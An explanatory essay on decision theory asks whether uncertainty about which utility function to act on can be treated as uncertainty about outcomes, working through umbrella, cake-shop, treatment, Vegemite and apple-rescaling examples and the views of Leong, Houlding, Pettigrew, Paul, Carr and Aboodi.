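# Can uncertainty about one's utility function be reduced to uncertainty about outcomes?

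## What is the difference between not knowing what will happen and not knowing what one wants?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it values. Most of it concerns outcome uncertainty, where the agent knows how much it would like each possible result but not which result its action will produce. An agent can also face utility uncertainty, where it doesn't know which utility function (numerical ranking of outcomes) it should act on, because it is unsure what it prefers or what is morally better. Decision theorists have a well-developed method for outcome uncertainty, and it would be convenient if the same method covered utility uncertainty.

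Chris Leong raised this question on 18 March 2019 in *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much informal work on decision theory. Leong suggested that an agent who discovered that apples were twice as valuable could pretend to have received twice as many apples. He asked whether this was correct and whether it was compatible with updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything. One reply objected that utility functions have no natural unit, so an average over several of them depends on a choice of scale. Another objected that utility functions curve, so twice as many apples are not usually worth twice as much.

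### Expected utility and its scale

The standard method divides a decision into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things the agent can do, states are the features of the world outside its control, and an outcome is what results when a particular act meets a particular state. A walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, has two acts and two states:

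| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes in each state, weighted by the probability of that state: EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u(A, s), where u(A, s) is the utility of the outcome that act A has in state s. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. The probabilities represent all of the walker's uncertainty, because the walker knows the utility of each outcome.

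The utilities come from preferences between gambles, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and, later, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We set the worst outcome (wet) at 0 and the best (dry and free) at 10. We then find the gamble between those two that the walker likes exactly as much as carrying the umbrella. If that gamble gives a one-half chance of "dry and free", carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5.

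Ranking the outcomes would not be enough to settle whether to take the umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the same order but replaces 0, 5 and 10 with 2, 4 and 8. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The new numbers describe a different person, who will risk a soaking if the chance of a dry walk without the umbrella is above one third, because 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8. The forecast chance is 0.4, which is too low for the original walker, who needed more than one half.

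The choice of 0 and 10 for the two ends, however, was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility in the table by 2 and add 3, the expected utilities become 13 and 11, and taking the umbrella is still the better choice. More generally, if v = a × u + b, with a greater than zero, the expected utility of any act A under v is a × EU(A) + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The ranking of acts therefore stays the same. Such a change is called a positive affine transformation. Even preferences over every conceivable gamble determine a utility function only up to such a transformation, much as temperature can be measured in either Celsius or Fahrenheit.

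The freedom to choose a scale is harmless with one utility function but not with two. Suppose two people both rank a holiday in Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and agree about every gamble among the three. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Cardiff may still delight one of them and be only the least bad option for the other. Their preferences don't determine how many units of one person's utility equal a unit of the other's. Likewise, an agent with two candidate utility functions needs a rule for converting units between them before it can weigh one against the other. A commenter on Leong's question used human and chicken lives to show how much the result can depend on that rule.

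### What counts as utility uncertainty

In *Types of Uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) list several things a decision-maker may be uncertain about, including which state of the world is the actual one, what an act would lead to in each state, and what value to attach to those consequences. They call uncertainty about value, or utility uncertainty, "ethical uncertainty", using "ethical" broadly to cover whatever matters to the agent, moral or otherwise.

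A person can know what they want and still doubt that the means will work. A walker may worry that her umbrella has holes or that the wind will blow it inside out, but she is clear about wanting to stay dry. The usual treatment is to split the state "rain" into "rain, and a sound umbrella" and "rain, and a leaky one". Bradley and Drechsler doubt that anyone can always list all the relevant conditions, but their doubt is about how much of the world an agent can describe, not about the agent's goals.

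Their example of a car separates the two kinds of doubt more clearly. Someone who enters a lottery for a new Porsche may not know how fast, safe or comfortable it is, and more facts would resolve that doubt. But a buyer can also know every specification of the latest Porsche and the latest Ferrari and still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety. Pure value uncertainty is the doubt that remains once the description of an outcome includes every relevant fact.

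A person can care about several things without being uncertain about their utility function. A buyer who wants speed, safety and comfort, and who knows exactly how much of one to give up for another, has a single known utility function that depends on all three. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a person has several rankings at once, one for narrow self-interest, one that allows for sympathy with others, and one for commitments that may conflict with both. A person could know all of these rankings and still feel torn between them. They are uncertain about their utility function only if they do not know which ranking, or which mixture, ought to govern the choice.

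A change in tastes is also different from uncertainty about them. A child who loves sweet drinks may correctly foresee preferring bitter ones as an adult, and have no doubt about either preference. Bradley and Drechsler argue that even when people cannot foresee how their tastes will change, their future tastes cannot always be treated as unknown facts about a future person. Someone choosing between the violin and fencing will probably come to appreciate the skills of whichever they take up. The decision helps form the taste, so it is implausible to describe the choice as an attempt to discover a preference that was there all along.

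People often use the same words for both kinds of doubt. Suppose someone deciding whether to pay more for eggs from better-kept hens says she is unsure how much a chicken's suffering matters. She may be quite sure that a given amount of pain is equally bad in any creature, but not know how intense a chicken's pain is or whether a chicken is conscious at all. This is outcome uncertainty, because she does not know how much pain her purchase would prevent. Or she may have a settled view of what the chicken feels but be unsure whether its pain should count for as much as the same pain in a human being, which is utility uncertainty. Many people presumably have some of each.

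The car example suggests a way to tell the two kinds of doubt apart, which is to fill in the facts and see whether any doubt remains. This works only if values are not themselves facts, and philosophers disagree about that. On the view that Bradley and Drechsler call ethical cognitivism, a judgement of utility expresses a belief about an objective normative fact, so one can be right or wrong about how much weight a chicken's pain has. They leave the dispute open. It may make no difference to the shopper at the egg counter, since either kind of doubt could lead her to pay the same premium. A reduction is appealing largely because one theory of choice may be enough for both kinds of doubt if they lead to the same choices.

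### Three meanings of "reduce"

People who say that utility uncertainty reduces to outcome uncertainty can have quite different operations in mind. A small version of Leong's case shows the differences. A value hypothesis, written θ, is one candidate utility function together with the supposition that it is the right one. An agent gives probability one half to each of two value hypotheses. An apple is worth 1 under θ₁ and 2 under θ₂, and an orange is worth 1.4 under both. We assume for now that these numbers are on a common scale, so that they can be compared across hypotheses. Leong made the same assumption when clarifying the case in the thread, by making the fruit worth some amount X in one situation and 2X in the other.

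The simplest approach is to replace the candidate utility functions with their probability-weighted average. The apple gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, which is more than 1.4, so the agent takes the apple. It chooses exactly like an agent that is certain an apple is worth 1.5. Averaging loses information about the original hypotheses, since an even chance of 0 and 3 would also give 1.5.

An agent that averages over utility functions has already decided to treat doubt about values like an ordinary risk. For an agent whose doubts about value are severe, Bradley and Drechsler recommend keeping the whole set of utility functions, and they mention the average as only one way to get a single number from it. Others are the minimum and a weighted mixture of the maximum and the minimum. An agent that used the minimum would value the apple at 1 and choose the orange.

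A second operation moves the value hypothesis into the description of the world, so that a state might be "rain, and θ₁ is the true hypothesis". For the fruit, the agent draws up a table with a column for θ₁ and a column for θ₂, each with probability one half. The apple has utility 1 under θ₁ and 2 under θ₂, and the orange has 1.4 under both, so the expected utilities are again 1.5 and 1.4. The agent still chooses the apple, but it has kept the hypotheses, and evidence can still change their probabilities. Utility uncertainty has become uncertainty about which state is actual, provided that states may include facts about value. Bradley and Drechsler allow this move but see a difficulty with it. Claims about value are much harder to settle than claims about the weather, so the agent has to assign probabilities to them with far less evidence.

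Leong proposed payoff rescaling, which changes the outcomes and leaves the utility function alone. Suppose the agent always uses the function from θ₁, which gives an apple a utility of 1. Wherever θ₂ would have been true, it replaces "one apple" with "two apples". The result is an even gamble between one apple and two, with expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, if a second apple adds as much utility as the first. This is the most ambitious of the operations, because the rewritten problem contains only amounts of fruit and their probabilities. It also places the strongest requirement on the outcomes, since every value that a hypothesis assigns must be the value the fixed function gives to some real or imaginary quantity of apples.

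These calculations are easy to confuse because they all give 1.5, but a person can accept one and reject another. Someone who thinks states can't contain facts about value, because there are no such facts, might still be willing to act on an average. And someone who favors enlarged states might see no sensible way to turn a doubt about, say, the importance of honesty into a larger or smaller amount of anything.

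### Updateless decision theory

Leong's question arose from a discussion of UDT, which is usually introduced with a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. After tails it asks the agent for $100. After heads it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, the agent knows this, and Omega will never come back. An updating agent revises its probabilities on what it has seen and then picks the best action for the case it is in, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses. A policy is a plan that states what to do after each possible observation. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected gain of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected gain of zero.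 Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed the theory that became UDT, on which the agent pays. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best agent is the one whose policy is best by its prior beliefs. The agent still knows that the coin fell tails, but it gives heads and tails the weights they had at the start, as cousin_it (2010) explained in the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT*, and by those weights paying is worth it. Nesov ended by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is really winning, and intuitions still differ. If the unknown is a value hypothesis instead of a coin, the corresponding agent might find out that it does not care about apples and go on paying for them because it might have cared.

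## Can an unknown utility function be treated as one more unknown fact?

An agent that doesn't know which of several utility functions is right can treat that as one more unknown fact. For the apple and the orange, this gave the same result as averaging the two functions, because nothing else in the example was uncertain. The two methods can lead to different acts when facts about the world are also evidence about the agent's values.

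### The enlarged decision problem

Suppose the world may be in any of several states s, and any of several value hypotheses θ may be true. An enlarged state is a pair (s, θ). The agent needs a probability P(s, θ) for each pair, and a number u(o | θ) for how good an outcome o is if θ is true. If o(A, s) is the outcome of act A in state s, then

EU(A) = Σ P(s, θ) × u(o(A, s) | θ),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. This is the formula from the umbrella example with a longer list of states. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, builds the list by joining each ordinary state to a sentence of the form "My utility function is uᵢ". The utility of an act in the enlarged state is then whatever uᵢ assigns to it in the ordinary one. The agent knows this new utility function completely and is unsure only which enlarged state is actual.

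Sometimes the agent can simplify the sum. If learning the state would tell it nothing about θ, the two are independent, so P(s, θ) = P(s) × P(θ) and

EU(A) = Σₛ P(s) × [Σ_θ P(θ) × u(o(A, s) | θ)].

The part in square brackets is the averaged utility of the outcome. Its weights are the same in every state, so the agent can work out the averages once, ignore the hypotheses from then on, and choose as if the averaged function were its own utility function.

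Without independence, P(θ) in the brackets becomes P(θ | s), the probability of θ given that the state is s. The same outcome may then have different average utilities in different states, so the agent can't safely replace the hypotheses with a single averaged utility function before considering the states.

### The two cake shops

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, describes a customer who can visit only one of two cake shops and must buy whatever cake is on offer there. One shop always sells chocolate cake. The other sells carrot cake on some days and sponge cake on others, and she isn't sure which of those she prefers. Her taste and the cake on sale are independent if the owner picks the day's cake at random, but not if she thinks the owner is good at guessing what the day's customers will like.

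Houlding gives no numbers, so we add some. She knows that chocolate cake is worth 0.6 to her. She likes exactly one of carrot and sponge, and each is equally likely to be the one she likes. That one is worth 1 and the other 0. If she averages first, carrot cake is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and so is sponge. The second shop then seems to be worth 0.5 whatever the owner does, so she chooses chocolate.

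Now suppose the owner matches her taste 80% of the time, whichever taste she has. The enlarged problem has these four states:

| | She likes carrot | She likes sponge |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot on sale | probability 0.4, utility 1 | probability 0.1, utility 0 |
| Sponge on sale | probability 0.1, utility 0 | probability 0.4, utility 1 |

The second shop is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she should go there. With these utilities, the shop's value equals the owner's success rate, and she should prefer it to chocolate whenever that rate is above 60%. Averaging first gives 0.5 for every rate, which is correct only if the owner is right half the time. If the owner got her taste wrong 80% of the time, the shop would be worth 0.2, so the average would be too high.

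Averaging gives the right value for the chocolate shop in all these cases because she gets the same cake there in every state. It can give the wrong value only for acts whose outcomes vary with the state. This error matters most when the agent is considering letting someone better informed choose for it, because the advantage of doing so is that the outcome will tend to match what the agent turns out to value.

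The customer could still use averages if she kept a separate one for each state. On a day when carrot cake is on sale, the chance that she likes carrot is 0.8, so carrot cake is worth 0.8 to her. Decision theorists call a utility function that varies in this way state-dependent. Houlding gives the example of a racegoer who would enjoy winning £100 on Red Rum more than on Desert Orchid, because she is fonder of Red Rum.

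A customer's taste can be correlated with the goods on sale even if the seller knows nothing about her. In another of Houlding's examples, the manager of a kiosk decides each morning whether to sell ice cream or hot dogs, based on the weather he expects. The customer's preference also depends on the weather. If she knows what the weather will be, she learns nothing more about what she will want from the manager's choice, and she can average using the probabilities for that weather. Otherwise, she again needs the joint probabilities of her taste and the goods on sale.

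Matters of taste probably produce many of these cases, because shops and friends try to offer people what they will like. Such cases are harder to find for moral questions. The weather forecast has no bearing on how much a chicken's pain matters, so someone unsure about that can usually average first.

### Adaptive utility

In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a theory of uncertain utility, which they called adaptive utility. In their theory, the utility function has an unknown parameter, θ, and the agent assigns probabilities to its possible values. Cyert and DeGroot were mostly interested in economic questions such as consumer demand. According to Houlding, they did not examine what θ was or what it meant to compare utilities under different values of θ. Houlding's thesis tried to supply those foundations.

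Houlding thinks ordinary behaviour shows that people are unsure of their own utilities. Buyers test-drive cars, and companies give away samples of new products, which would make little sense if customers already knew how much they would like them. His recurring example is a woman choosing fruit for lunch who has eaten many apples but has never tasted a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she has to buy it before she can taste it.

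Houlding calls θ the agent's "state of mind". It represents a complete set of true preferences, which the agent may be unaware of and cannot choose. The woman at lunch may change her opinion about whether she prefers bananas, but on this account there is already a fact about it. Adaptive utility is then the expectation of u(· | θ) over the possible states of mind, which makes it the averaged utility defined earlier. (Cyert and DeGroot used the name for the function of outcome and θ together, before any averaging.)

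Houlding calls utility functions "commensurable" if they are on a common scale. He defines this using gambles whose prizes are pairs of a reward and a state of mind. For three pairs with utilities u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃, the functions are commensurable if the agent is indifferent between getting the middle pair for certain and a gamble that gives the best pair with probability u₂/u₁ and the worst pair otherwise. That probability is correct when u₃ is zero, but in general it should be (u₂ − u₃)/(u₁ − u₃), so that the gamble has an expected utility of u₂. The same method fixed the walker's utility for carrying an umbrella, except that the prizes now include a state of mind.

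Houlding's main result, Theorem 4.2.1, applies to an agent who accepts six standard axioms of rational preference, including completeness, which requires the agent to be able to rank any two options. Houlding takes the probabilities of the states of mind as given and considers the case where they are independent of the state of the world. Adaptive utility is then the only function, up to a positive affine transformation, that ranks decisions in the order the agent prefers them and assigns a gamble between two decisions the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

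Each candidate utility function exists by the usual theorem for known preferences, so their expectation exists too, and any expectation has the averaging property. The rest of the proof must show that the agent's preferences follow this function and no other. Houlding does this by treating the utility numbers as prizes. In the fruit example, choosing an apple becomes a lottery with an even chance of the prize "1" or the prize "2". He applies the axioms a second time, to lotteries over these numbers, and obtains a unique utility function for them. Since the numbers are already on a common scale, that function can return each number unchanged, and its expectation is the adaptive utility.

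A sceptic would resist the second application of the axioms. Houlding sees no additional reason to reject them there, provided that the functions are commensurable and that it is reasonable to have preferences about gambles nobody could play, but these are substantial conditions. An agent might judge each fruit by the lowest value that any hypothesis assigns to it. Such an agent treats doubts about value differently from ordinary lotteries and would refuse the gambles in Houlding's definition at the odds he specifies, so the theorem gives it no reason to change its mind. The theorem does show that an agent should maximise the average if it already has a common scale and accepts the axioms for lotteries across states of mind.

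Houlding acknowledges that his theory adds little when there is only one decision to make. The agent then chooses as it would under classical theory if its true preferences were the ones it expects to have. Classical theory with state-dependent utilities can handle even the cake-shop example if it is a one-off choice. He expects his theory to make a difference only over a sequence of decisions, in which an agent can find out what it likes.

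### Comparing pairs that nobody can choose between

The price of all this is that the agent must answer some very strange questions. When we gave chocolate cake a utility of 0.6, we implied that the customer has a particular attitude to a gamble. She must be indifferent between two things:

- having chocolate cake as a person who likes carrot cake;
- having carrot cake, with a 0.6 chance of being a person who likes it and a 0.4 chance of being a person who doesn't.

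A baker could provide the cakes, but no one could offer her the gamble, because no one can give out her true taste as a prize.

Houlding accepts that this is hard. He replies that completeness already requires an ordinary agent to rank hypothetical options. That is true, but a walker comparing an umbrella with a gamble on getting wet is considering something that could happen to her, and she has probably been in both situations. By contrast, if Houlding is right that true preferences are fixed, the cake customer has only ever had one set of them.

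The answers to these questions can determine what the agent does. One of Houlding's examples is a patient choosing a treatment. She scores the speed of recovery, t, and the mildness of the side effects, s, from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Under θ₁ she cares only about speed, so her utility is t. Under θ₂ she cares about both equally, so it is 0.5t + 0.5s. She takes the best and worst results under θ₁ as 1 and 0. She then decides that the best result under θ₂ would be as good as a 0.7 chance of the best under θ₁, and the worst under θ₂ as good as a 0.2 chance of it, with the worst under θ₁ as the alternative each time. Her utility under θ₂ therefore has to run from 0.2 to 0.7, and it becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.5t + 0.5s). (Houlding prints 0.3 and 0.4 instead of 0.2 and 0.5, but those figures would put the worst result at 0.3.)

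We can add two treatments to see what difference this makes. One is fast and has severe side effects (t = 0.8, s = 0), and the other is slower and has none (t = 0.5, s = 1). The patient thinks θ₁ and θ₂ equally likely.

| | Under θ₁ | Under θ₂, original scale | Under θ₂, patient's scale | Average, original scale | Average, patient's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast treatment | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
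| Slow treatment | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.5375 |

She should take the slow treatment on the original scale and the fast one on her own scale. Her beliefs about medicine and her ranking of the treatments under each hypothesis are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from her answers about the impossible gambles.

She didn't need all of those answers, though. The 0.2 raises both treatments equally under θ₂, so it cannot affect her choice as long as the treatment has no effect on which hypothesis is true. The 0.5 can affect her choice because it halves the differences between treatments under θ₂. She has to know how an improvement under one hypothesis compares with an improvement under the other, but she doesn't have to decide which kind of patient it would be better overall to be. Houlding points out that an earlier method of Craig Boutilier's, which requires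 every candidate function to have the same best and the same worst outcome, also involves comparing combinations of reward and state of mind.

### Experiences one has never had

Some people's difficulty starts earlier, because they can't say how good an outcome would be under any description they can give of it. The philosopher L. A. Paul pressed this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches a person something they could not learn without having it. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is a trivial example, and having a first child is her main one. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), Paul claims that people who do not know what being a parent is like cannot rationally decide to become one on the basis of what they think it would be like. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she describes a hole in the calculation where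 the value of the experience should go.

Her argument applies if people's utilities are real attitudes that come before their preferences, and if rational people must use those utilities when they deliberate, as Pettigrew (2017) explains in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*. Many decision theorists think instead that a utility function merely summarises a person's preferences. On this view, someone who can choose between adopting a child and staying childless has a preference whether or not they can imagine the result, so there is no unknown utility to discover.

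For people who take utilities to be real, Pettigrew proposes making the unknown utility part of the description of each state. Suppose someone thinks that being a parent might have a utility of −12, 3 or 10 for them. They split the state "my application to adopt succeeds" into three, one for each number. They still don't know which state is actual, but they know the utility of adopting in each. If 30% of parents report the lowest value, 60% the middle one and 10% the highest, and the person has no better evidence, they might use those figures as their probabilities. If the application is certain to succeed, adopting has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If life without a child has a utility of zero, they should narrowly decide against adopting, even though 70% of parents report a positive utility.

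One might object that the person can't list the possible experiences, let alone give them probabilities. Pettigrew responds to this in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*. He can list the familiar tastes Vegemite might have, but it may taste like nothing he has ever eaten, and he can't describe that possibility in advance. He therefore lists possible utilities instead of tastes, since every possible taste has some utility for him. The value of eating Vegemite is then the sum of u × P(his utility for eating Vegemite is u) over the possible values of u. He can also narrow the range, since the taste will surely be better than severe pain and less good than seeing a loved one happy.

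Replying in the comments on the post, Paul agreed that orthodox decision theory could handle the problem in Pettigrew's way, but she thought the solution "normatively unacceptable" for decisions as important as having a child. She argued that if the number is all a person needs, they cannot use their imagination to narrow the range, and the uncertainty is so vast that the choice comes close to rolling a die. If they need to understand what the number stands for in lived experience, they can't have that understanding beforehand and would have to choose on other grounds, such as needing more help on the farm.

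Pettigrew accepted the first side of the dilemma. Doctors are also very uncertain whether a drug will work for a particular patient, so they look at what happened to similar patients. Would-be parents can do the same with the testimony of other parents. Paul had pointed out that many parents feel pressure to say they are happy, and that it is hard to know which parents are similar enough to oneself. Pettigrew replied that statisticians face both problems all the time, and that we can give unreliable testimony less weight. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, likewise argue that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had.

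Paul's other objection is that such a choice would not really be one's own. Someone who decides to become a parent on the basis of a survey has, she thinks, given up the first-person perspective and is like someone who follows the morality of their social group without sharing it. I find Pettigrew's

 reply to this convincing. If he learned that the parents in the survey differed drastically from him in all their other values, he would stop relying on their answers. He would have no reason to stop if he were simply deferring to the majority, so he must be using the survey as evidence about himself.

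The survey also requires a common unit of utility. One parent's 10 and another parent's −12 are evidence about a third person's utilities only if all three use the same scale, and preferences alone do not determine one. In the comments on Pettigrew's post, a reader called Greg asked whether treating utilities as real would distinguish between a utility function and its affine transformations. In the Vegemite case, Pettigrew has a natural way to set the unit, because all his hypotheses about his own tastes agree about pain, money and the happiness of people he loves, and differ only about Vegemite. Parenthood is harder, because it may change how much a person values nearly everything else.

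Vegemite is also an easy case because much of the doubt about it is really outcome uncertainty, which a mouthful would resolve.

### The correct moral function, whichever it is

Jennifer Carr proposed a way to handle moral uncertainty in *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020). Philosophers had usually imagined an agent that divides its confidence among moral theories and then has to compare the units of one theory with those of another. According to Aboodi's *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (2022), Carr's agent divides its confidence among hypotheses about how valuable its options really are. Those values are given by "the utility function determined by whichever moral theory is in fact correct". Because there is only one such function, the agent can maximise the function's expected value much as it would for any other unknown quantity, and Carr claims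 that it never has to compare theories.

An unknown utility function is hard to treat as one more unknown fact because even the correct function has no fixed unit, so different hypotheses about it may use different units. Aboodi illustrates this with a man who is unsure whether he may eat fish. He finds a blog post in which Peter Singer recommends maximising one function, and an old manuscript in which W. D. Ross recommends maximising another. He can describe his doubt as being about which function is correct, without mentioning theories, but he still has no reason to think that Singer's function and Ross's use the same unit.

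Aboodi thinks that Carr's method can work when the agent builds the hypotheses herself. His example is a woman called Inti, who has conflicting intuitions about eating fish. She first supposes that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, and gives eating the fish a value of 1 and avoiding it −1. She then supposes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Missing a meal she craves seems just as bad to her as before, so avoiding the fish is still −1, but eating it is now −6. She thinks the two suppositions are equally likely. Eating has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5, and avoiding has −1, so she avoids the fish.

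Inti can compare the numbers because she kept the same unit in mind throughout, and her intuitions gave her a reason to treat the missed meal as equally bad on both suppositions. Aboodi argues that if she decided that each function represented a moral theory, she would be comparing the theories too, with the same justification. He therefore suspects that an agent can apply Carr's proposal only where she could have justified comparing theories directly.

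## Can payoffs or probabilities be rescaled to do the same work?

If an agent measures its value hypotheses in one unit, as Inti did, it may not need to add them to the states. It could instead keep a single utility function and change the payoffs, as Leong proposed, or keep the payoffs and change the probabilities. From here on, we assume a common scale and ask when these changes leave every choice unchanged.

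### Finding an outcome with the right value

Let u be the utility function that the agent keeps, and let u(x | θ) be the value of outcome x if hypothesis θ is true. For every x and θ, the agent must find an outcome y with u(y) = u(x | θ), then replace x with y in the decision table wherever θ is true. Each entry keeps its value and probability, so each act keeps its expected utility. This requires the range of u (the set of values it can take) to contain the range of every candidate function u(· | θ).

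In the comments on *Is there a difference between uncertainty over your utility function and uncertainty over outcomes?*, a user called waveman objected that utility functions curve. Waveman conceded that one could "kind of" handle doubts about utility by adjusting the outcomes, but called this "the primrose path to hell". Leong replied that if utility is the square root of the number of apples, the agent can multiply the apples by four instead of two. He wanted to know whether some adjustment of this kind is possible.

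Whether payoffs can be rescaled to do the same work depends on the utility function. Suppose that any quantity of apples is worth twice as much under θ₂ as under θ₁, and that the agent keeps u, its utility function under θ₁. If θ₂ is true, the agent has to replace x apples with the quantity y that solves u(y) = 2u(x).

| Utility of x apples | Half an apple becomes | One apple becomes | Ten apples become | Rule |
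|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 20 | 2x |
| √x | 2 | 4 | 40 | 4x |
| ln(1 + x) | 1.25 | 3 | 120 | x² + 2x |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 1.55 | impossible | impossible | works only below 0.69 apples |

Leong's answer is right for the square root, since √(4x) = 2√x for every x. With the logarithm there is still always a suitable quantity, but no single multiplier gives it. Twice ln(1 + x) is ln((1 + x)²), so the agent has to multiply one apple by 3 and ten apples by 12. (The 1 inside the logarithm gives "no apples" a utility of zero.)

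The last function levels off, as we might expect if the agent can eat only so much fruit, and utility stays below 1 however many apples the agent gets. One apple is worth 0.63 under θ₁ and 1.26 under θ₂, but no number of apples is worth 1.26 under the function the agent kept. Doubling the utility of x apples becomes impossible once 2(1 − e^(−x)) reaches 1, which happens when x is ln 2, or about 0.69 apples.

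The agent could have avoided this by keeping the function from θ₂ and replacing x apples under θ₁ with a smaller number y. The equation is then 2(1 − e^(−y)) = 1 − e^(−x), which always has a solution. One apple becomes 0.38 of an apple, and even an enormous pile becomes about 0.69. When the functions have different ranges, the agent should keep the one with the widest range.

This doesn't help if no candidate's range contains all the others, which can easily happen if apples might turn out to be bad. A commenter asked Leong whether the agent would then pretend to have received negative apples, and Leong replied, "We could take apples away." Suppose the agent already has ten apples and a linear utility function. If each apple is really worth −1, it can treat a gift of three apples as a loss of three, but it can't treat a gift of twelve as a loss of twelve, because it has only ten to lose.

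Even the gift of three requires adding a constant to the utilities. If apples are bad, the ten in the cupboard are bad too, so having thirteen is worth −13. To treat this as having seven, which is worth 7, the agent must add 20 to every utility under that hypothesis. Like the 0.2 on the patient's scale, the 20 can't change the choice as long as the agent's acts don't affect whether the hypothesis is true.

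The replacement can be something other than fruit. If a bad apple is as unpleasant as a mild headache, the agent can write "mild headache" in the table. The more kinds of outcome u covers, the more likely one of them is to have the right value.

### Using chances of a prize

When no outcome has the value that payoff rescaling requires, an agent can use a gamble between outcomes instead. In the same way, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes determined the walker's utility for carrying an umbrella.

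Let m and M be lower and upper bounds on the utilities that the hypotheses assign. The agent chooses a good prize with utility 1 and a bad prize with utility 0. It replaces outcome x under hypothesis θ with a lottery that gives the good prize with probability (u(x | θ) − m)/(M − m) and the bad prize otherwise. The lottery's expected utility equals the probability of the good prize, so each act's new expected utility is its old expected utility minus m, all divided by M − m. This is a positive affine transformation, so the ranking of acts stays the same.

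With the function that levels off, every value under either hypothesis lies between 0 and 2. An apple becomes a 32% chance of the good prize under θ₁ and a 63% chance under θ₂. If the hypotheses are equally likely, taking the apple gives the agent a 47% chance of the good prize, which it compares with the chance from each of its other acts. The agent is then uncertain only about which prize it will get.

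This repair fails if some hypothesis sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, because there is then no M or no m. Linear utility with an endless supply of apples is an example, though simple doubling works there. If the lists of outcomes and hypotheses are finite, a highest and a lowest value exist, so the lotteries always work. No one will ever hold these lotteries, which are a way of writing down the values that the agent already had.

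### Why nobody can spend a pretended apple

The agent must work out what its acts lead to before it replaces any outcomes. Suppose θ₂ is true, so an apple is worth 2 and an orange 1.4. The agent has one apple and can swap apples for oranges, one for one. It should keep the apple. But if it has already replaced the apple with "two apples", it will plan to swap them for two oranges worth 2.8 and end up with one orange worth 1.4. The same mistake could lead it to start a pie that needs two apples.

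Pretended apples can cause errors even when the agent only collects real ones. Suppose the agent has the logarithmic function and gets one apple on Monday and another on Tuesday. Applying the rule to the final total of two gives 2² + 2 × 2 = 8 pretended apples, which is correct because ln(1 + 8) is twice ln(1 + 2). If the agent instead applies the rule to each delivery, each apple becomes three, which makes only six.

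The agent must therefore use real quantities to predict what it can trade, cook or eat, and pretended quantities only to value the final result. Waveman didn't elaborate on the "primrose path", but an agent could go wrong by confusing the two. An agent that keeps them separate makes no mistakes, but it doesn't save any work. To find the right number of pretended apples, it must first know u(x | θ), which it could have put straight into the table.

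### Moving the stakes into the probabilities

The agent can also leave the fruit alone. If we double every value under a hypothesis, we change the expected utilities in the same way as if we had doubled the hypothesis's probability. Suppose we write u(x | θ) = k(θ) × v(x | θ), where k(θ) is a positive number that we can call the stake. If the agent's evidence about θ doesn't depend on the state or the act, the expected utility of getting x is

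Σ P(θ) × k(θ) × v(x | θ).

Only the product P(θ) × k(θ) matters here, so the agent can combine the credence (degree of belief) P(θ) and the stakes k(θ) into one weight. With credences of 1/2 and 1/2 and stakes of 1 and 2, the products are 0.5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent can then treat the stakes as equal.

In the fruit example, an apple was worth 1 or 2 and an orange 1.4. If we give θ₂ a stake of 2, we have to halve all of its values, including the orange's:

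| | Apple | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Credences 1/2 and 1/2; apple worth 1 or 2, orange worth 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Weights 1/3 and 2/3; apple worth 1, orange worth 1.4 or 0.7 | 1 | 0.93 |

Both numbers in the second row are two thirds of those above them, so the agent takes the apple either way. This method turns a doubt about apples into a doubt about oranges. Unlike payoff rescaling, it doesn't require any outcome to have a particular value, so it works for utility functions that level off and for apples that turn out to be bad.

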